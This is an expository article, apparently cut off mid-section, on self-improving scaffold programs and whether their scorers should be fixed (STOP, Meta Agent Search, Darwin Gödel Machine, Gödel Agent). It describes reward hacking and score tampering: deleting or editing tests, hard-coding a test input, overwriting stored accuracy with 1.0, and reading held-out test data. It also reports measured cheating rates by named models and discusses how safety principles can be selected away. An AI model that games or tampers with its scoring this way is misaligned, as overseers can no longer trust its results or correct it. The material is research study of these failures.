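# Fixed external utility functions in self-improving scaffold programs

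## Self-improving scaffolds and the parts of their scoring

A scaffold is the program code around a language model. It determines what goes into the model's prompt, which tools the model can use, what carries over from one call to the next and what happens to each answer. Suppose a team wants a model to repair bugs in small Python programs. The simplest scaffold sends the model a broken program once and returns the reply. A better one asks for five repairs, runs some tests on each and returns the repair that passes the most tests. The model is the same in both, but the second scaffold will usually fix more programs because it needs only one good repair out of five and can use the tests to find it.

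Since 2023 researchers have built systems that write such scaffolds automatically. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) described scaffold design as an optimization problem in which the candidates are programs and the quantity to maximize is how well the model does its tasks when a given program directs it. A language model can propose the candidates because it can write programs. In some systems the scaffold rewrites itself, and in others one program rewrites many. Usually a score determines which versions are kept.

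Designers disagree about whether a self-improving scaffold should be able to change the program that scores it. STOP (Zelikman et al.) and Automated Design of Agentic Systems keep that program fixed. Gödel Agent lets the system edit the improvement process itself. Other systems let the search replace its scorer if the new one passes a fixed check. The scorer in a working system has half a dozen parts, and the system may be able to access some of them but not others, so the disagreement is hard to follow when the scorer is treated as a single object.

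### The improvement loop

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training, and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many authors now say "harness" for the same thing. Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *HGM-Dual*, state the goal as finding the harness with the highest expected score. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that task $x$ comes up, and $J$ the score that the scaffold's output $\Sigma(x)$ earns on it. The quantity to maximize is then

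$$V(\Sigma) = \sum_{x} p(x)\, J\big(x, \Sigma(x)\big)$$

This is the average score over all possible tasks, with common tasks counting for more than rare ones. There are too many tasks to compute the average exactly and too many programs to try them all, so a real system estimates the average on a sample of tasks and searches for better programs by trying some of them.

In each round of the trial, the system proposes a change to the current scaffold, runs the changed version on the sample tasks, scores the results, and keeps or discards the change. In the bug-repair example, the five-answer scaffold might fix 31 of 60 sample programs. A language model reads the scaffold's code and its failures, and proposes putting the error message from a failed test into a second prompt. The new version fixes 36, so the system keeps it. The next proposal shortens the prompt, but that version fixes only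 33, so the system goes back to the one that fixed 36. Ren and colleagues write the decision to keep or discard a change as a gate, in which the patched scaffold replaces the old one if a verifier accepts it, and otherwise the old one stays.

Many systems keep an archive of earlier agents and their scores, and can branch from any of them. HGM-Dual, which improves planning agents, picks a parent from its archive and writes up to three modified copies, one open-ended and two aimed at the parent's most frequent errors. It runs all of them on the same tasks and archives only the best. On a travel-planning benchmark, Paul and colleagues raised the share of fully correct itineraries from 25% to 64% while generating at most 4,000 plans. They estimate that 1,000 plans cost $400 to $800 in model fees, even before the search makes the agent more elaborate. That expense is one reason limits on calls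 and running time are part of the scoring set-up.

When a search picks the highest-scoring version, part of that score is luck on the particular tasks. Researchers therefore check whether the gain is real on held-out tasks, which the search never uses. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, studied a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. They used 48 problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark to guide the search and reported the chosen version's result on the other 100.

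The model's weights stay frozen throughout. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) still uses a fixed model, with a source-code repository as the scaffold. The ambition behind such work is old. Good (1966), in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, argued that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines. A scaffold that rewrites itself around an unchanging model is a limited form of this idea. It can get more out of the model, but the same model proposes every change. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues say that their system falls short of full recursive self-improvement.

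### What a score consists of

The word "score" covers both the utility function and the scorer. The utility function is a rule, such as "the share of sample programs that the scaffold repairs". The scorer is the running code that computes it, together with the data and logs that this code reads. Anyone with write access can tamper with the scorer's code, its inputs or its outputs, but not with the rule itself. The scoring setup also includes a rule for choosing among scored versions and limits that make the scores comparable. The table lists all of these parts for the bug-repair example.

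| Part | In the bug-repair example | What a change to it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | The script that runs the tests and works out the pass rate | Count every program as repaired |
| Tasks and answers | The 60 broken programs and their tests | Remove the hardest programs or the failing tests |
| Logs and outputs | The repaired programs, and the printed test report from which the script counts passes | Print "passed" for a test that never ran |
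| Stored results | A file with one pass rate for each version | Replace 0.52 with 1.0 |
| Selection rule | The controller that keeps the version with the highest rate | Keep the newest version whatever its rate |
| Limits | Ten minutes and fifty model calls per program | Give one version five hundred calls |

Each of these can lie inside or outside the editable region, meaning the code and files that the system may change as it improves itself. The team might put the scaffold in one folder, give the system write access only to that folder, and keep everything else on another machine. It might instead put everything in a single repository for convenience and let the system edit all of it. Most arrangements fall somewhere in between. For example, if the scoring script is stored elsewhere but reads a test report from the scaffold's folder, it will add up whatever the scaffold has written there.

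The outputs can never be wholly outside the scaffold's reach, because the scaffold has to produce them. In HGM-Dual, the editor, a language model that rewrites the planning agent, may modify three named files and the Python files in one folder of tools, but not the scoring code. It is also instructed to add logging statements to the code it writes, each with a verdict of pass, fail or skip. A summarizer compares these verdicts with the real outcomes to brief the next editor, so the verdicts influence what the system tries next even though they do not enter the score. In one example from Paul and colleagues, the agent's own check reported a pass on a travel case that failed and a failure on five cases that succeeded. The summarizer could detect the mismatch only because the outcomes came from code outside the editable region.

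Limits on things like model calls are easy to overlook because they seem like minor details. Zelikman and colleagues at first wrote their limits into the prompt of the program that the system was rewriting, and later versions of the program dropped them. A scaffold that makes more model calls than others may well score higher without being better designed, so losing a limit makes the comparison unfair even if the scoring script is perfect.

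Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, turned the placement of these parts into an experiment. Their agents worked on machine-learning tasks in a workspace that held a training script, an evaluation script and the data, including the test data that training was not supposed to touch. The agents could propose changes to any file. Atinafu and Cohen then compared four arrangements. In one, everything was open. In another, they computed the score from clean copies of the evaluation code outside the workspace. A different one blocked the training script from reading the test data but left the evaluation script editable, and the last combined both protections. They ran scripted attacks, 120 per arrangement for each of two language models, and the outcome was all or nothing:

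| Arrangement | Attacks on the evaluation code | Attacks that read the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open | All succeeded | All succeeded |
| Clean scoring code outside | None succeeded | All succeeded |
| Test data blocked | All succeeded | None succeeded |
| Both protections | None succeeded | None succeeded |

A scripted attack shows that an exploit is possible, but not how often an agent would try it. Whether scoring is "external" depends on what is possible. In the second arrangement, the scoring code was fully external, yet the reported number was still worthless as a measure of what the trained model had learned. Even the combined protection is external only up to a point, since Atinafu and Cohen did not study attacks on the operating system.

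In *VeriEvolve* (2026), agents write the evaluator, and the system freezes it before searching for better workflows. People outside the project wrote a separate verifier, which no model sees. It never ranks workflows, but it helps determine which evaluators go on to the next stage. The evaluator and verifier agreed on 113 of 122 states that no evaluator had seen during its construction. The scorer thus stays fixed during the search, but it was written by the same kind of agent that the search is trying to improve, and it has inherited some blind spots. Other designs let the evaluation change during the search. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that after such a change, a higher score can reflect a different agent, a different criterion, or both.

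### Reading, calling and changing the scorer

A system can have three kinds of access to a scorer. It can read the scorer by seeing the scoring code or the tests, call it by submitting a candidate and getting a score back, or change it by altering the code, the data or the records. "Out of reach" can mean that the system lacks any one of these. A designer can grant each permission separately, and useful systems need some of them. For example, the five-answer scaffold works only because it can call the tests.

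STOP gives its improver, the program that turns a solution into a better one, a scoring function to call and a text description of that function, which usually includes its source code. Zelikman and colleagues found that replacing the code with a plain English description led to fewer substantial improvements. HGM-Dual may also show its editor the scoring code, and it tells the editor to target the failures that most affect the score. Neither design gives permission to change that code. Seeing the code can help the improver or editor concentrate on what matters, but it can also reveal weaknesses in the scoring that they could exploit.

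Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the effect of each kind of access in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for coding tasks from existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that recognizes prime numbers to reject 7. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. With full access to the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in a set based on real bug reports from GitHub.

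When the experimenters hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on the honest tasks and prevented the models from editing the tests. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing them. It did not stop a model from writing code that recognized the exact test case and returned the expected wrong answer, such as a single line that returns "not prime" if the number is 7. Letting models submit several times and learn which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on the honest tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

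The percentages come from 2025 models working on single tasks, with no scaffold under revision, so they do not transfer to self-improving systems, although the mechanism does. Write protection removes one way to get a false score. Reading and calling the utility function still provide information that can be used to find other ways, but the same information drives honest progress, so a designer who cuts off all access makes the search slower or less effective.

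### Reward hacking and score tampering

Reward hacking means getting a high score through behaviour the designers did not intend, whether or not the scorer is altered. Zelikman and colleagues found an example in a task that involved predicting labels for strings of bits. The scoring code divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test cases. A generated program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the designers' unaltered scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1000%. This could happen if the predictions were in a column of 100 and the answers in a row of 100, because the numerical library would compare every prediction with every answer. About half of the 10,000 comparisons would match by chance, and dividing 5,000 matches by 100 cases gives an accuracy of 5,000%.

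Score tampering is the narrower case in which the system changes the scorer, its inputs or its records. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a large, mostly harmless change to a scaffold in which two edited lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The tasks run properly and the scoring code measures them correctly, so the false number appears only in the stored results, which the selection rule reads.

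A program that deletes a failing test tampers with the score. A program that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer, or a training script that reads the test data, hacks the reward without changing the scorer. Neither definition depends on the model's intent, which is much harder to establish than an edit to a file.

Wang and colleagues use a broader term, "harness tampering", for edits that break an integrity condition anywhere in the loop. They sort these edits by the function affected: running a version, evaluating it, selecting among versions, recording results, or passing material to later rounds. The term also covers problems such as unauthorized access and missing components, which may not change the score, so a count of harness tampering can be larger than a count of score tampering over the same edits.

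## The case for a scorer the system cannot edit

Under the first view, a system may freely rewrite its scaffold, but people write the utility function before the search begins and no step of the search can replace it. Some designers who take this view let the program that writes new versions rewrite itself, while others keep that program fixed too. Both groups fix the scorer partly because a search has to compare scores from different rounds, and partly for safety, because something outside the system must be able to stop it if it goes wrong.

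### How STOP improves its own improver

STOP is the easiest system to start with because its equations show exactly where the scorer sits. Zelikman and colleagues define a task as a pair $\tau = (u, s)$, where $u$ is a utility function and $s$ is a starting solution in the form of program text. In the bug-repair example, $s$ could be the scaffold that asks for one repair and returns it, and $u$ the share of the sample programs that it fixes. An improver $I$ takes the utility function, the solution and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution:

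$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

Ideally $u(s')$ is much higher than $u(s)$, but nothing in the definition guarantees it. To measure how good an improver is, STOP runs it on every task in a collection $D$, scores the solutions that it returns and takes the average. This average is the meta-utility:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big)$$

For example, an improver that turns three starting programs into programs scoring 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has a meta-utility of 0.7.

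An improver is itself a program, and the meta-utility gives a number to programs of that kind. Together they make up a task like any other, so STOP can hand this task to the improver:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The old improver appears twice on the right-hand side, once as the program that runs and once as the text to be improved. The meta-utility $\hat{u}$ appears only as an input. The output is text, which the loop runs as the next improver and never as the next scorer. A new improver may contain its own scoring function and use it to sort its candidates, but the loop still passes the same $\hat{u}$ to the next round.

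### The seed improver

The loop needs a first improver, $I_0$, which people have to write. The one that Zelikman and colleagues wrote is a Python function of about twenty lines, most of them the text of a prompt. It works as follows:

1. Take three inputs: a starting solution, a utility function and a language model.
2. Give the model the role of an expert researcher and programmer who is good at optimizing algorithms.
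3. Write a message that contains the code of the starting solution, followed by a description of the utility function. The message asks for an improvement that is new and more than trivial, with the idea first and then the code.
4. Work out how many replies to request. This is either the number that the model can give in one call or the number of times that the utility function may run, whichever is smaller.
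5. Request all the replies at once, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is a setting for randomness, and at this level the replies differ from one another.
6. Extract the program from each reply.
7. Run the utility function on each program and return the one with the highest score.

In the first round of self-improvement, the starting solution is the seed's own source code and the utility function is the meta-utility $\hat{u}$. The model reads the seed and proposes several replacements. The meta-utility tests each one on the tasks, and the seed returns the one with the highest average score, $I_1$. $I_1$ then improves its own code in the same way, using whatever search strategy the model has written into it.

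STOP fixes the scoring code and the tasks, but the model may rewrite the selection rule in step 7. The outer loop accepts whatever the improver returns without comparing it with the previous version. Zelikman and colleagues remark in their theoretical analysis that nothing in the framework except the seed favours programs that maximize the score over programs that minimize it. The fixed score still has some indirect control, because an improver that ignored the utility function would usually return worse solutions, get a low meta-utility and lose to the other candidates. This works only while the improver choosing among candidates still uses the score.

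The seed also chooses only among the new programs, not the original, so if every proposal is worse than the original, the seed returns a worse program. A fixed scorer makes it possible to detect this decline but does not prevent it.

### Why the utility function comes in two forms

The improver calls the utility function to score its candidates. The language model needs a text description of that function because it cannot optimize for a goal that isn't in its prompt.

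The description also states the limits on running time and calls. Zelikman and colleagues moved these limits there from the seed's prompt, where later improvers had dropped them. An improver can still leave the description out of its prompt, but it cannot edit the description. One disadvantage they saw is that the model may pay less attention to limits that are separate from the code it is improving.

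The description of the meta-utility shows how precise such limits can be. It is a short program that specifies that the function can run only 37 times. The meta-utility tries each improver five times, and in each trial the improver may make at most six calls to the language model, with at most six replies per call. The limit of 37 is six times six, plus one. A model that reads this description can plan a search that fits the budget.

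Zelikman and colleagues did not test why descriptions purely in English led to fewer substantial improvements. A likely explanation is that source code includes details that a summary omits. In the main experiment, for instance, the code specifies the length of the inputs, the number of training examples, the amount of noise and how the scorer compares predictions with answers, none of which would appear in an instruction to predict the labels as accurately as possible.

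The description does not have to match the real scorer exactly. Zelikman and colleagues usually hid logging code and random seeds, which do not affect the goal, and simplified the code for timeouts. In the main experiment, the description gave a limit of 100 milliseconds per test, but the actual timeout was two seconds.

The description of the meta-utility states that the score is an average over a set of tasks, but it also leaves out what the tasks are. When the model rewrites an improver, the code it sees has placeholders where a task and a solution will later go. This makes it hard to write an improver that is good at only one particular task.

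### The noisy-parity experiment

Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP mainly on learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labelled 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A program receives 100 labelled strings, a few of them with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 new strings. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Standard algebra solves the problem quickly when all the labels are correct. Computer scientists conjecture that noise makes it intractable for long strings, though ten bits are manageable. Zelikman and colleagues chose the problem because it is difficult, quick to test and less well known than others, so fewer solutions are available online.

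The utility function was a program's average accuracy on 20 instances of the problem, each with its own hidden subset. The set $D$ contained five identical copies of this task, because both the model and the improver behave randomly and a single trial would be unreliable. Zelikman and colleagues based the reported results on 50 further instances not used in the search. They ran the whole loop five times with GPT-4, making about 3,000 calls to the model per round in each run.

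The seed improver had a meta-utility of about 61%. Zelikman and colleagues also ran two simpler methods ten times each. The first made a single attempt at an improvement and never called the utility function. It scored 57.7% on runs without errors and 49.6% when runs with errors were included. The second, a greedy improver, made as many calls as it could, kept the best result, and repeated this until its budget ran out. It scored 64.2%. The greedy improver uses the score heavily, but people chose its strategy in advance, so comparing against it is a good test of whether a strategy the model writes for itself adds anything.

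With GPT-4, the average score on the new instances rose over the rounds of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues plot the later gains but do not give numbers for them. Individual runs could still get worse from one round to the next, partly by chance and partly because an improver that is better at improving parity programs is not necessarily better at rewriting itself.

The model proposed many well-known search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few candidates and develops each further. One improver reached its final form after ten rounds. It first began to vary the temperature as its calls ran out, then to stop early when it made no progress. In the seventh round it started alternating between trying new ideas and refining old ones, and the eighth round added a counter to determine which was working better. The meta-utility stayed the same throughout, so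 a fixed scorer leaves a good deal of room for changes to the search.

Weaker models did badly under the same scorer. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop 25 times with GPT-3.5, and only 12% of the runs improved by at least 3%, while the average fell. The seed program initially did better with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand rounds.

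Zelikman and colleagues saw two failures with GPT-3.5 that they did not see with GPT-4. First, some of its strategies, such as replacing text at random with a small chance of changing each line, did little harm to the short parity programs but damaged the longer code of the improver. Second, in other runs most proposals made the code worse, so an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged could score best. When that improver worked on its own code, it returned the same code, and progress stopped. Mixtral, an open-weight model, declined more slowly, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

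The seed, the task and the scorer were the same for all three models, so the quality of the proposals accounts for much of the difference. A fixed scorer cannot supply good ideas, but it let Zelikman and colleagues see both the rise and the decline on one scale. The GPT-4 in these runs dates from March 2023, so the results do not show what a recent model would achieve in the same loop.

### What the meta-utility leaves out

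STOP's meta-utility measures how well an improver improves solutions to ordinary tasks. It does not directly measure how well the improver improves improvers, the skill later rounds depend on. Zelikman and colleagues rely on the intuition that an improver that is good at the first will also be good at the second, and they list the indirect measurement as a limitation.

They also describe a score that covers both skills. It applies to a maximizer $M$, a program that takes a utility function and produces a solution without needing a starting point. Let $\tilde{u}(M)$ be its average score on ordinary tasks, and choose a probability $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The new score is

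$$u^{\lambda}(M) = \begin{cases}\tilde{u}(M) & \text{with probability } \lambda \\ u^{\lambda}\big(M(u^{\lambda})\big) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 1/2$, the scorer in effect tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the scorer tests $M$ on the ordinary tasks. If it lands tails, $M$ writes a new maximizer, and the scorer tosses the coin again for that one. The scorer tests $M$ half of the time, the maximizer that $M$ wrote a quarter of the time, and the next one an eighth of the time. The definition is recursive but not circular, because the coin eventually lands heads. On average the process uses a maximizer $1/\lambda$ times, or twice in this example.

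Such a score takes more compute to evaluate, and the experiments did not use it. But people could write $u^{\lambda}$ once and never let the system change it, and it would still reward skill at self-improvement. This answers one possible complaint about fixed scorers, that they can only reward ordinary work.

### Meta Agent Search

In STOP, the program that makes the improvements is also the program being improved. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) separated these roles in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. They describe any automated search for agents as having three parts: a space of possible agents, an algorithm that explores it, and an evaluation function that scores each agent. In their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, a language model acts as a meta agent and writes the task agents.

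The meta agent works within a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles routine matters such as sending prompts to a model. It only has to write one function, "forward", which receives a task and returns an answer. The meta agent decides everything that happens in between. For example, the whole five-answer scaffold for repairing bugs would fit into one "forward" function.

The search begins with an archive that may already contain agents designed by people. In each round, the meta agent receives a description of the problem area, the framework code, and the archive of earlier agents with their results. Its instructions are to propose an interesting new agent and to maximize the performance measure. It replies with its reasoning, a name, and the code, then reviews this reply twice. In the first review, it compares the design with those in the archive, suggests a different one if the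 idea is not new, and looks for mistakes. In the second, it checks the code against a list of common errors.

The search then runs the new agent on validation questions with known answers. If the program crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and can correct the code up to five times. The new agent then goes into the archive with its score, and the next round starts. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on one set of puzzles and 30 on each of four other benchmarks.

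Designs don't need a minimum score to enter the archive. In the simple loop for bug repair, the score determined whether a version survived. Here the meta agent uses the scores to see which earlier ideas worked, then decides how to use that information. Designs with low scores can still be useful. On the puzzles, for example, the best agent combined three ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had immediately led to a high score.

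Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 to run the task agents. They tested the agents on 800 held-out questions for each of three benchmarks and 166 for the science benchmark. The table compares the best agent from each search with the best of seven agents designed by people and with a method that only rewrites prompts. Reading comprehension is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. Scores on the other benchmarks are the percentage of correct answers.

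| Benchmark | Best design by people | Rewriting prompts only | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| School mathematics in several languages | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Questions from many subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large. In the last two rows, the margins of error are about three points either way, so the ranges overlap. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did not know enough to answer these questions, in which case no scaffold could help much. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and require working out a rule for changing a grid of coloured squares. The best agent solved 13.7% of them, compared with 8.0% for the best human design. These scores show only what a search could add to GPT-3.5 in 2024, at a cost of about $300 to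 $500 per run.

People's choices outside the search also affected the outcome. When Hu and colleagues started with an empty archive, the reading comprehension score fell from 79.4 to 73.9, but the mathematics score rose from 53.4 to 67.5. They suggest that the search explored a wider range of strategies when it had no examples to follow.

The meta agent uses the same model and instructions in every round, and only the archive changes. Meta Agent Search therefore does not rewrite its own improver, so it is self-improving only in a loose sense. Hu and colleagues mention improving the meta agent as future work. Their system shows that a search can make considerable progress with both the improver and the scorer fixed.

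### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the agents rewrite themselves, which the meta agent of Meta Agent Search could not do. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent on one project and confuse it on another. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore uses a benchmark score instead of a proof to evaluate each change.

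The search starts with a single coding agent, a frozen language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive. An agent's chance of being chosen rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent studies the logs from its own benchmark run and proposes a feature that it lacks. The system turns this proposal into a programming assignment, and the parent carries it out on a copy of its own code. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

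The benchmark consists of programming tasks, and rewriting an agent is also a programming task, so the score is meant to measure skill at both. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage over STOP, where skill at a downstream task such as noisy parity might have little to do with skill at self-improvement. They also call the link between the two skills a key assumption, and repairing other people's software may still require different abilities from redesigning a coding agent.

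The agents can change their tools, prompts and workflow. They cannot change the benchmark or how the system maintains the archive and chooses parents. One sentence in the paper's ethics statement is confusing because it includes the agent's code "and evaluation harnesses" in the scope of self-improvement, but in the method description the agents edit only their own code.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python software projects, and they used a version in which people had checked that every task is solvable. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. On the full set of Polyglot, which contains tasks in several programming languages, the best agent solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. It did far better than Aider, an established coding agent whose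 developers had tested it on Polyglot for over a year. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the agents, so these figures are well behind what current models achieve.

The search on Polyglot used only 50 tasks, and the best agent scored 38.0% on them. The starting agent scored 14.0% on those tasks and 14.2% on the full set, so the 50 tasks were no easier for it. Some of the best agent's apparent lead probably came from choosing the winner on so few tasks.

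The agents made practical changes, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it and replacing a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model judge which was best. This judge is a kind of scorer that the agent wrote and could change. But it only selects among the agent's own answers, and the fixed benchmark then scores the answer the agent submits. A fixed external scorer is therefore compatible with any number of editable scorers inside the scaffold.

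Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. In one comparison, the starting agent wrote every new version, so the improver was fixed, as in Meta Agent Search. The agents improved in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. In another, they removed the archive, so the system always built on its latest working version. It made very little progress on SWE-bench because one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, and that lineage continued only because the archive kept agents despite such drops in score.

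These comparisons are good evidence for an editable improver and for an archive. They are not evidence for or against an editable scorer, because the benchmark was the same in all of them. The three systems differ in most other respects, as this table shows.

| Part | STOP | Meta Agent Search | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that writes new versions | Editable | Fixed | Editable |
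| Scoring code and tasks | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Choice of what to build on | Editable, inside the improver | Left to the meta agent, under fixed instructions | Fixed formula |
| Versions that the system keeps | Only the latest improver | Every agent, with its score | Every agent that can still edit code |

### Comparing versions and measuring progress

The most basic reason for a fixed scorer is that it keeps scores from different rounds comparable. The designers of these systems mostly take this for granted, but a small calculation shows what depends on it. Suppose the scorer changes from $\hat{u}$ to $\hat{u}'$ between two rounds. The apparent gain is then the sum of two differences:

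$$\hat{u}'(I_t) - \hat{u}(I_{t-1}) = \big[\hat{u}'(I_t) - \hat{u}'(I_{t-1})\big] + \big[\hat{u}'(I_{t-1}) - \hat{u}(I_{t-1})\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much better the new version is than the old one under the new scorer. The second measures how much the old version's score changes solely because the scorer changed. In the bug-repair example, the better scaffold fixed 36 of 60 programs, or 60%. If the new scorer dropped ten programs that this scaffold could not repair, the same scaffold would fix 36 of 50, or 72%. All twelve points would come from the second bracket. With a fixed scorer, that bracket is zero, apart from chance.

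Comparability matters even more in a system with an archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine may choose between an agent from round 5 and one from round 70, and the meta agent in Meta Agent Search reads the scores of all earlier agents. If the scorer changed, the old scores would be on a different scale from the new ones. The system could run every stored agent again, but this would add a lot of time when a single search already takes two weeks.

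Scores from a fixed scorer can still differ in reliability. To save money, Zhang and colleagues first tested each agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it could edit code. On SWE-bench, they brought only the most promising agents up to 200 tasks each. A score of 40% from 60 tasks is less certain than the same score from 200, even though each task is scored by the same rule.

Another reason is that people want to know whether the system is making progress, and the system's own assessment is not enough. Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine make changes without first proving that they help. Zelikman and colleagues point out that any attempt at improvement may make things worse and lead to further decline. Such systems have no protection except measurement, which people can use only if they know what the number means. An outside benchmark also allows comparisons with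 other systems. Zhang and colleagues could compare their agents with Aider because both had worked on the same kind of task. Hu and colleagues built all the human-designed agents in the same framework as the meta agent's designs so that every agent faced the same conditions.

### A part that can stop the rest

The safety argument concerns controlling the system as well as measuring it. Zhang and colleagues discuss giving a self-improving system written principles of conduct from the start, but they see that it could be difficult to get the system to keep them. They briefly suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest.

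Under selection, a principle that the system can edit will survive only if it barely lowers the score or if the score rewards it. Suppose a principle requires a coding agent to ask for permission before it deletes files. If asking takes time and lowers the benchmark score, versions without the principle will score higher and have more descendants. This requires no intent to remove the principle. The call limits in STOP disappeared in much the same way, since programs that ignored them scored better when nothing enforced them.

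Zhang and colleagues have in mind a part that can halt the run, which would have to detect unacceptable behaviour whatever the score. A scorer only ranks versions, and even a very low score usually just means that the search builds on a different version. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent with a low score can still become a parent.

Zhang and colleagues did not build such a part and used more ordinary safeguards. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that limited their effect on the host computer, and a time limit ended runs that took too long. The archive recorded which agent each new one came from. People watched the agents' performance and their changes to the code, and decided whether to stop.

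### What a fixed scorer costs

Preventing the system from editing its scorer protects the measure but does not correct any faults it already has. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify undesirable behaviour over many generations. People can add the missing properties to the evaluation if they notice the omission.

A fixed scorer also has to exist before the search starts. According to Zelikman and colleagues, STOP needs a utility function that people can describe and a computer can evaluate with few resources, and many tasks have none. Hu and colleagues note the same problem with tasks such as judging essay quality, which have no correct answer to check against. They also consider their own scorer wasteful because it is expensive to run and reduces each trial to a number, without using the detailed logs that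 might explain why an agent failed. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly solves this by letting each parent agent read its logs, which gives it more information but no control over the score.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on whether an alternative would do better. The experiments with these three systems do not show whether one would, because none of them compared a fixed scorer with an editable one. They show that scaffolds can improve a great deal under a fixed scorer, which removes one possible objection to it, but they do not show that fixing the scorer caused the improvement or made it safer.

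Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents edit the rules for the archive and for choosing parents in this version, but they named making those rules editable as future work. They also suggest that the tasks could change along with the agents, so that a single objective no longer limits what the system can become.

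## The case for making the improvement process itself editable

Some designers object to any part of a self-improving system that people write once and the system can never change, because they think it limits what the system can become. They object mainly to a fixed improver, the program that makes the improvements. In Meta Agent Search, for instance, the meta agent follows the same instructions in every round, so any weakness in those instructions affects every agent it designs. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents remove this restriction by letting the improver rewrite itself. Taken literally, the objection also covers the scorer, but the designers of these two systems treated the scorer differently from the improver.

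### The regress argument

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang et al., 2024) and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) both argue for an editable improvement process by pointing to an infinite regress. Suppose a fixed program improves the bug-repair scaffold but can only rewrite prompts. The scaffold will then never get a new tool. The team could write a second program to improve the first, perhaps by enabling it to write tools, but then the second program is fixed, and its design limits how the first can change. However many levels the team adds, people will have designed the top one and nothing will improve it. A self-referential program avoids this regress because it can read and change all of its own code, including the code that makes the changes, and so does not need another level above it.

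The argument shows that a fixed improver sets some limit, but not that the limit matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that can write Python could in principle build any computable program. The same is true of the fixed meta agent in Meta Agent Search, which also writes Python. Its fixed instructions don't put any scaffold out of reach, but they affect how likely it is to find a good one in thirty rounds. Self-reference also leaves some things fixed, since people still write the first version and the same frozen model proposes every change.

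The argument for letting an improver rewrite itself is weaker when applied to scorers. A fixed scorer does have a similar limitation, since it rewards only what its designers thought to measure, and a second scorer that corrects the first would need a third to correct it. But a team can use the score to check whether a rewritten improver is better. To check a rewritten scorer, the team needs some other measure, which is either fixed or has to be checked in the same way.

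### How Gödel Agent rewrites itself

Yin and colleagues call the part of an agent that solves tasks its policy, $\pi$, and the improver its learning algorithm, $I$. With a fixed improver, one round looks like this:

$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t), \qquad r_t = U(\mathcal{E}, \pi_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, such as a set of mathematics problems with their answers, $U$ is the utility function, and $r_t$ is the current policy's score. In Gödel Agent, the improver becomes both an input and an output:

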